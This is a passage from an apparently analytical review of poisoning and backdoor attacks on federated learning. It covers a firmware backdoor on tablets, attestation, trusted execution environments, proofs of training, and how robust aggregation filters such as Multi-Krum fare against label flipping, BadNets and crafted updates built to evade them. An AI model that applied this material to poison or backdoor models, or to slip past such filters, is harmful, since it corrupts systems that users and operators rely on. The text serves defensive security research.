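A smaller case from February 2026 is more worrying for attestation. *Divide and conquer*, a report by the Russian security company Kaspersky, describes a backdoor called Keenadu in the firmware (the system software that comes with the device) of tablets from several manufacturers. The backdoor loads into every app when the app starts, and its operators can then run code of their choice inside the apps they target. Kaspersky concludes that this makes Android's sandbox meaningless on the infected tablets.

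With that access, an attacker could probably change both the training examples and the model update of any app that trains inside its own process. The version Kaspersky analysed shuts itself down inside system apps that belong to Google's services, so it would not have affected a training runtime in one of those apps. Its developers appear to have chosen this behaviour and could presumably reverse it.

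The firmware carried valid digital signatures. Kaspersky thinks someone inserted the backdoor while the manufacturer or a supplier was building the software, so the maker signed it along with everything else. If so, the device would pass a check of its software against the maker's signature. Unlike BadBox 2.0, Keenadu operates on devices that have Google's own apps, and it stays inactive unless both the Google Play Store and Google Play Services are present.

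It isn't clear whether these tablets would pass a federated learning server's checks. Google told Android Authority (*Multiple brands of Android tablets shipped with built-in malware*, 2026) that its malware scanner, Play Protect, guards against known versions of Keenadu, and advised users to make sure that their device is certified. But a brand can stay on Google's list of certified devices until somebody finds a problem. The digital-rights group EFF noted in October 2024 that Google had removed the tablet distributor Dragon Touch from the list after EFF investigated a tablet with potential malware.

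The Record's *New backdoor found in Android tablets* reports that just over 13,700 users worldwide had so far encountered Keenadu or one of its modules. That is 0.0014% of a billion phones, well below the ceiling for model poisoning, but it would be almost 0.04% of the phones available for the Japanese model, or about four times the ceiling. No single language model would be trained on all of those tablets, since the infections are spread over Russia, Japan, Germany, Brazil and other countries. However, the true number of infections may be higher, because Kaspersky can count only those it detects.

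The court, the FBI and Kaspersky don't describe anyone using infected devices to poison a federated model, and the attacks by Bagdasaryan, Shejwalkar, Xie and their colleagues are simulations. The lack of real attacks in these sources is weak evidence that deployed systems are safe, because a company whose server receives only the average of the updates could easily miss an attack, and a company that noticed one might not publish it.

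### Making the client train honestly

If a provider could force every client to run the prescribed training, attackers could only poison their data. The server would then receive only updates that this training can produce from some dataset, though an attacker could still choose the most harmful of them.

Attestation of the device and app is the least demanding way to attempt this, and Google used it in the older Gboard design. It has three main gaps. The genuine software will also train on false data, a manufacturer may have signed firmware that already contains malware, and an attacker may alter the software in memory after the phone has passed the check. Researchers are trying to make the evidence more specific. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) applies attestation to clients that may send arbitrary updates. *Poisoning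 Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (2024) uses proofs of execution, which are meant to show that a particular program ran on a device, not merely that it is installed.

A stronger method is to run the training inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor. A TEE keeps the rest of the machine from interfering with a program and can prove to an outsider which program it is running. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes this guarantee as execution that nobody can affect "except by the inputs", which largely limits an attacker to data poisoning. The protection also has to cover the training settings and the order of the examples.

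According to Daly and colleagues, Intel's OpenFL can run training in trusted execution environments (TEEs) on the clients' machines. A TEE on the server checks which code ran on a client before accepting its update. *ExclaveFL* (2024) also aims to make claims about federated training verifiable. Such designs look most practical for hospitals and banks, where a few dozen suitable servers could cover the whole federation. They would also guard against an institution's staff altering the training software.

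The weakness of a TEE on a client's machine is that the attacker may have physical access to the processor. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) rules physical attacks on TEEs out of scope because such attacks take great sophistication and have no known remedy. That exclusion is easier to accept for Google's servers, which are in a data centre, than for a machine that belongs to the suspected attacker. The paper also excludes side channels, which leak information through things like timing, and flaws in the processor itself. Side channels mainly threaten privacy, but a processor flaw that let an attacker change the running program would give them back control of the update.

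One of the Keenadu tablets also shows how little a TEE protects if only part of the software runs inside it. The tablet had a TEE to prevent copying of high-quality streaming video. Its first firmware release was clean, but Kaspersky found the backdoor in every later version it examined up to May 2024. To protect a model update, a device would have to run the whole training computation in the TEE, from reading the examples to signing the result.

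### Proving the computation instead of trusting the chip

The server can use cryptography to check training without trusting the client's hardware. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. In the earlier notation, the client would prove that it holds some dataset D for which its update equals Φ(w, H; D). The server would learn that the update came from honest training, but nothing else about the phrases.

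*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* reports that some proofs of a computation take only a few hundred bytes and the verifier can check them in milliseconds, however long the computation was. Producing a proof takes more work than checking it. With the most compact kinds, the prover's work grows faster than the computation itself. In another system, Libra, the prover's work grows in proportion to the computation, but the proofs are longer and take more time to check.

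Training on one example takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter, so a phone that trains a million-parameter model on 1,000 examples does about six billion operations. The proof has to account for all of them, on a device that can work only while it is charging and idle. In the older Gboard system's Japanese run, 6.5 million of the available phones received an ordinary training task at least once and never completed one. Adding a proof would presumably cause more phones to fail.

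The survey describes the efficient use of these proofs in federated learning as an open problem. It describes range proofs, which show that a number lies within given limits without revealing it, as more promising in the near term. A phone could use one to prove that the norm of its update is within the bound, even when secure aggregation hides the update from the server. This is much simpler to prove than honest training, but a model poisoner could still choose the update's direction freely.

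Even a perfect proof that a client ran the training code correctly would not show where its data came from. A phone could pass the check while holding 200 copies of "my money is with" followed by the name of the attacker's bank. A proof could cover the data's origin only if a trusted component, such as a camera with its own signing key, authenticated each example, and the attacker could still choose what to put in front of the camera.

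### Moving the training off the phone

Google's newer Gboard system avoids most of these difficulties because the phone no longer does the training. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) sketches the design, and Daly and colleagues describe how it works.

Before a phone uploads anything, it checks a public log for the exact program that will be allowed to use its data. It then encrypts the data and links it to that program. A key service running in TEEs releases the decryption keys only to the approved program in a TEE on the server. The program trains the model and adds random noise to the results for privacy before releasing them. This prevents Google from reading the uploads and the phone's owner from altering the computation.

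The new design restricts the attack in all three dimensions, limiting even an attacker with full control of a phone to something close to no-box, offline data poisoning. The attacker can no longer write the update directly. They can't read the model during training because phones no longer receive it, although they can still read the finished model if Google ships it to their phone. They also have to act before training starts, because the program can't use anything that arrives later.

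The new program also makes it harder for a client to take part more often than others. The older system favoured phones that were available often or at unpopular hours. The new one spreads uploads evenly over training. For the English model, it used each device's upload at most three times in 5,000 rounds, at least 1,822 rounds apart. A last-minute burst of malicious participation, like the one Tolpegin and colleagues simulated, is no longer possible.

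An attacker can still tamper with the upload. Someone with full control of a phone can encrypt and send any record that the server's program will parse, including records that no one could produce by typing. They may also be able to pose as many phones. Eichner and colleagues designed the system to protect a user's privacy even if every other participant is fake. That guarantee limits what the model reveals about the user, but it doesn't stop fake participants from training the model on bad data.

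The system's privacy protections make uploads hard to check, because no engineer can open a suspicious one. Any filter has to be part of the approved program, which is public, so attackers can study it before they upload. The operator can load private code that processes each user's data separately, so a test that judges one upload at a time could perhaps stay secret, but a test that compares many users' uploads would have to be public.

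The computing requirements look manageable for small models. Google trained on as few as 14 machines, and the English model took three weeks instead of two months. The largest model so far has 10 million parameters, and Daly and colleagues expect much larger ones to need graphics processors inside the TEEs. Uploads also expire, so with keys that last 30 days, more time spent collecting data leaves less time for training.

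Google adopted the design for privacy and speed, so other companies might do the same without considering poisoning. The systems that Apple described in 2021 and Meta described in 2022 both train on the device. Meta's system uses TEEs on the server, but only to combine updates that phones have already computed. This protects users from the server but doesn't stop an attacker on the phone from choosing what to send.

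## How the server's aggregation changes the difference

Norm bounding removes the model poisoner's advantage in update length but still lets the model poisoner choose the update's direction. If the server limits every update to length τ, and f of the n clients in a round are malicious, either kind of attacker can move the model by at most fτ/n in that round.

Suppose one direction is the most harmful in a given round, and the damage is proportional to how far the model moves along it. A model poisoner who knows that direction can move the model the full distance. A data poisoner whose best dataset gives an equally long update 60° away from it moves the model half as far, since cos 60° is 0.5, and needs twice as many clients to do the same damage. If data poisoners could reach ten times as many clients, as Shejwalkar and colleagues assume in their ceilings, they would do more damage than model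 poisoners at any angle below about 84°. Even getting that close requires aiming, because two unrelated directions in a model with millions of parameters are almost exactly at right angles.

### Why trained updates can look normal

Filters such as Multi-Krum screen for updates that differ from the rest. A client that flips labels still trains on genuine images, with the same software and learning rate as everyone else, so the length of its update is often ordinary. A filter can then distinguish the update only by its direction, but honest updates also point in different directions when clients hold different data.

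*FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) tested label flipping and several crafted-update attacks against the same filters, with 50 clients training on handwritten characters. It measured each filter's accuracy as the share of clients, honest and malicious, that the filter classified correctly. One filter, SignGuard, rejects updates of unusual length and then groups the rest by the signs of their values. Its accuracy was 85–90% under label flipping. Under the Little Is Enough attack, its accuracy was 85% while up to a fifth of clients were malicious, and fell to 60% as their share grew. Another filter, FedDMC, compresses each client's model to a few numbers and looks for small separate groups. Its accuracy was 70–80% under most attacks but only 60% under label flipping.

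So neither kind of update is always harder to detect. These scores also make the filters look better than they are, because a filter that accepted every client would score 80% when a fifth of clients are malicious and 60% when two fifths are.

### When the plain average does better

If attackers can only falsify labels, a filter may do more harm than good. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this claim for attackers who can change any number of labels but don't alter the inputs or the software. The proof assumes that all clients hold the same number of examples and take part in every round. Each client computes a gradient from one random example, blends it with its earlier gradients and sends the result. The proof allows non-convex losses, so it isn't limited to simple models.

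The result depends on three quantities:

- δ is the share of clients that are malicious.
- ξ is the largest distance between one honest client's gradient and the average honest gradient. It measures how much honest clients differ.
- A is the largest distance between a malicious client's gradient and the average honest gradient.

Peng and colleagues measure error by the squared length of the average honest gradient, averaged over training. The gradient is zero where honest training would no longer change the model. With a plain average, the part of the error that never goes away is of order δ²A². With a robust rule it is of order ρ²ξ², where ρ is how far the rule's output can be from the honest average, divided by the largest distance between an honest message and that average. The hidden constants are the same in both bounds.

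Every rule has a ρ of at least δ/(1 − 2δ) or 1, whichever is smaller. With 30% of clients malicious, ρ is at least 0.75, while the corresponding value for the plain average is 0.3. If A and ξ are about equal, the plain average has the better guarantee. This guarantee is also the best possible up to a constant factor, because Peng and colleagues prove that any method that cannot tell which clients are honest has an error of at least order δ² times the smaller of A² and ξ².

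Whether A and ξ are about equal depends on the clients' data. For softmax regression on images with K classes, the paper proves that neither can exceed 2√K times the length of the longest client-average image. When each honest client holds only one class, ξ comes within a constant factor of that limit. A filter then has little basis for distinguishing a label flipper from an honest client with unusual data.

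The filter can also discard useful updates from honest clients. Suppose ten honest clients each hold images of a different digit, and a certain pixel is lit only in 7s. At the start of training, the model gives every digit a probability of 0.1. The client with the 7s sends an update that raises the weight between that pixel and the label "7" by 0.9, and the other nine clients' updates leave it unchanged. Averaging the updates raises the weight by 0.09, so the model starts to learn. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values gives 0, so the model learns nothing from that pixel.

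The experiments used ten clients, one of them malicious. The malicious client flipped labels using Shejwalkar and colleagues' static or dynamic method, but the dynamic method used the current global model instead of a stand-in. The table shows percentage accuracy for a two-layer network on MNIST, with static flipping applied to every label. FABA repeatedly discards the update farthest from the average. Centred clipping limits how far each update can lie from the previous round's result. LFighter, a defence designed to counter label flipping, searches the output layer's gradients for a small, dense cluster.

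| Rule | Mildly different clients, attack | Very different clients, attack | Extremely different clients, no attack | Extremely different clients, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 94.2 | 83.3 | 94.6 | 85.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 92.7 | 80.5 | 80.1 | 72.6 |
| FABA | 94.1 | 94.3 | 86.8 | 77.3 |
| Centred clipping | 94.0 | 83.1 | 91.6 | 82.8 |
| LFighter | 94.3 | 94.5 | 86.8 | 81.6 |

The plain average did best when clients differed extremely, but calling it "more robust" is misleading, because the attack lowered its score by 9.5 points and the trimmed mean's by only 7.5. The trimmed mean finished far behind because it was already 14.5 points behind the plain average with no attacker present. When clients differed somewhat less, LFighter and FABA beat the average by 11 points. Averaging is therefore easiest to justify when honest clients have least in common, mostly because filtering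 honest clients' updates hurts performance.

The choice of defence then depends on the expected attacker. A group of hospitals with very different data that fears only careless or dishonest labelling has good reason to average the updates. If an administrator at one of the hospitals can rewrite its update, averaging is the worst choice, because A has no upper limit and the guarantee no longer holds.

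Norm bounding is a possible compromise. If the limit is loose enough to leave honest updates unchanged, a malicious update's distance from the honest average is at most the limit plus the length of that average. A is then finite for model poisoners too, and the server still includes every honest client. This argument goes a step beyond what the paper proves, and A can be finite but still too large. PoisonedFL, an attack by Xie and colleagues, ruined models under norm bounding when a sixth of the clients were malicious.

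### Two results on label flipping that seem to conflict

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi found that flipped labels did nearly as much damage as Little Is Enough under the median and the trimmed mean. This does not confirm that robust rules are poor protection against false labels, because they compared two attackers under the same rule, while Peng and colleagues compared several rules under the same attacker.

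The conditions also differ. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's clients all drew images from the same mixture, and the attacker saw the honest gradient before choosing each set of labels. Peng and colleagues' attacker never saw that gradient, and the average did better than the other rules only when clients' data differed greatly. With evenly split data, nearly every rule they tested worked well, though centred clipping did worse than the others on CIFAR-10 under dynamic flipping, and the plain average was visibly the worst for softmax regression. Neither paper combines carefully chosen labels with very different clients, the case in which a filter would probably be least effective.

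### Both attacks in one benchmark

In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the same general settings for data and model poisoning. Every client took part in every round. Some runs split the data evenly among clients and others unevenly. Clients sent either a single gradient or the result of several passes over their data.

The table gives percentages averaged over all these conditions. The first two columns show the model's accuracy under eight attacks that craft updates to make the model worse. The last two show the success rate of seven targeted attacks, mostly backdoors, which Zhang and colleagues group under data poisoning.

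| Rule | Accuracy under crafted updates, MNIST | Accuracy under crafted updates, CIFAR-10 | Targeted success, MNIST | Targeted success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 | 57.9 |
| Norm bounding | 77.9 | 65.4 | 75.6 | 54.5 |
| Median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 | 54.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 61.8 | 69.2 | 62.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2 | 64.6 | 32.5 | 8.6 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 18.8 | 46.3 |
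| FLAME | 76.6 | 67.4 | 22.2 | 17.9 |

Norm bounding recovered 15.5 points of accuracy on MNIST and 8.2 on CIFAR-10, but lowered the success rate of targeted attacks by only 1.1 and 3.4 points. This is what we would expect if norm bounding mainly removes the advantage of long updates. Multi-Krum greatly reduced the success rate of targeted attacks, but did worse than no defence against crafted updates on MNIST. Several of the attacks that craft these updates search for the most harmful update that stays as close to the others as honest updates do, and one was built to fool Krum.

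The two groups of attacks have different goals, however, so 77.9% accuracy and 75.6% success cannot be compared directly. Five of the seven targeted attacks also alter the training procedure or the update. Only label flipping and BadNets, which adds a small pattern to some training images and relabels them, leave the software unchanged.

BadNets and model replacement are a fairer comparison within the benchmark, since both plant backdoors. The first two rows of the next table show their success rates, averaged over the defences. The other rows show the share of clients that the filters misclassified in Mármol Campos and colleagues' test. All numbers are percentages, and higher is better for the attacker.

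| Task and goal | Malicious share | Rule | Poisoned data | Crafted updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, backdoor | Same for both | Average over defences | 73.3 | 58.4 |
| CIFAR-10, backdoor | Same for both | Average over defences | 74.2 | 57.3 |
| Handwriting, lower accuracy | Up to 20% | SignGuard | 10–15 | About 15 |
| Handwriting, lower accuracy | Above 20% | SignGuard | 10–15 | Up to 40 |
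| Handwriting, lower accuracy | Range tested | FedDMC | About 40 | Mostly 20–30 |

BadNets had the highest average success of all seven targeted attacks on both datasets. It also left normal accuracy on MNIST at 94.2%, compared with 69.9% for model replacement. A model poisoner could send the same updates that BadNets produces, so controlling the update can't make an attacker weaker. Zhang and colleagues think the more elaborate attacks do worse because they have many settings that must be tuned for each dataset. Their results show that, at least for backdoors, a simple data attack is hard to beat without that tuning.

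Hiding also limits the damage a model poisoner can do. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy across the defences was 71.2% with no attack, 70.1% under Little Is Enough and 50.3% under plain random noise. Little Is Enough had done severe damage in its inventors' own tests, but the benchmark used the original formula for the size of the shift, which Zhang and colleagues say made the shift too small on this dataset.

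In a separate test on MNIST, raising the share of malicious clients from 10% to 48% lowered accuracy by a further 15 to 35% under the three strongest crafted-update attacks. Under the three strongest targeted attacks, accuracy hardly changed, but the attacks' success rose by 4 to 37%.

Zhang and colleagues recommend Krum or Multi-Krum against data poisoning and FLAME against model poisoning. This advice is reasonable when clients have similar data. When clients sent single gradients on CIFAR-10 under the targeted attacks, accuracy with Multi-Krum was 73.7% on evenly split data and 52.0% on uneven data. Norm bounding gave 71.0% on even data and 74.7% on uneven data. This agrees with Peng and colleagues' finding that excluding clients can reduce accuracy when honest clients differ.

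### What platforms offer, and a more practical test

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 14 federated learning platforms, nine from industry and five from academia. All support plain averaging, and 11 list no defence against poisoning. Of the other three, IBM's platform offers Krum, while Alibaba's FedScope and the academic platform Flower offer both Krum and Bulyan, a rule built on Krum. If operators use what their software provides, most of them average updates without a filter, the setting in which a model poisoner has the greatest advantage.

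The survey may overstate their exposure, because it covers what the software includes and an operator can add a rule. Twelve of the 14 platforms also offer differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the model reveals little about any one participant. Differential privacy usually requires a limit on the length of each client's contribution, so an operator who turns it on may also get norm bounding if the server applies the limit to each client's whole update.

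Chen and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks on image, text and tabular data. Ten of the 100 clients took part in each round, and the server used plain averaging with no defence. Their "ideal" setting had evenly split data and uniform devices. In the "practical" setting, clients had different data, some did less training, and some lost their connection before the server could use their updates. They measured the attacks' success over the last tenth of training, how much it varied, and how well the model did its normal task.

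In the ideal setting, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many datasets. In the practical one, results depended heavily on the data:

- On Texas100, a set of hospital discharge records, edge-case backdoors kept working, but model replacement and two other attacks were much weaker.
- On Purchase100, the shopping records, an attack that splits its trigger among several clients had high success at one malicious share, but normal accuracy collapsed at the same point.
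- On CIFAR-10 and both text datasets, several attacks still succeeded often, though on CIFAR-10 some varied a lot from round to round.

Having more malicious clients did not always make attacks more successful. The paper attributes the weaker results partly to attackers taking part less often. But it defines the two settings as differing only in the clients' data, devices and connections, so comparing them cannot show how much participation matters.

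Chen and colleagues also forbid the attacker to multiply updates, arguing that multiplication damages normal accuracy and would attract attention. Model replacement without multiplication is close to ordinary training on backdoor data, so its poor results are little evidence of what an attacker can achieve by controlling the update. The restriction also partly limits the size of updates, as norm bounding would, but the researchers impose it and the server doesn't enforce it. A real model poisoner could ignore it if the server used a plain average.

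The paper calls 1% to 10% of clients a practical malicious share. That is 10 to 100 times Shejwalkar and colleagues' ceiling for data poisoning (0.1%) and 100 to 1,000 times their ceiling for model poisoning (0.01%). With 100 clients, the smallest possible malicious share is 1%. A single malicious client would take part in about 50 of 500 rounds and supply a tenth of the updates in each, which is closer to what would happen in a small federation than in federated training for a phone keyboard.

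The paper also understates the threat from attackers when it puts the chance of attacking five rounds in a row at 0.001% and calls this almost impossible. That figure is correct for one particular client. If ten of the 100 clients are malicious, however, the server picks at least one of them in about 67% of rounds, and the chance of this happening five rounds in a row is about 13%.

Chen and colleagues' software includes label flipping and other untargeted attacks, but the paper omits the results for these attacks because they were incomplete. It therefore does not compare the measured effects of label flipping and crafted updates in either setting.

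### Where label flipping is too weak a test

Label flipping represents data poisoning fairly well when the attacker wants a wrong answer on rare inputs, because that attack consists mostly of putting false labels on genuine examples of those inputs. It represents other backdoors poorly. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, label flipping aimed at a particular class succeeded 26.6% of the time on MNIST and 9.1% on CIFAR-10, averaged over the defences, while BadNets exceeded 70% on both. The goals differ slightly, since BadNets needs its pattern in the image, but both attackers had the same access.

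It is also too weak to test how well a filter or an average withstands attempts to lower accuracy. Many of Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi's crafted images got past Multi-Krum, and none of the benchmarks here includes an attack like theirs. Peng and colleagues' guarantee has a similar limitation because it assumes the attacker cannot change the inputs. As a vector of pixel values, an all-white MNIST image is about three times as long as a typical digit. An attacker who can choose both the image and the label could therefore make A two or three times as large, and the error term for the plain average grows with the square of A.
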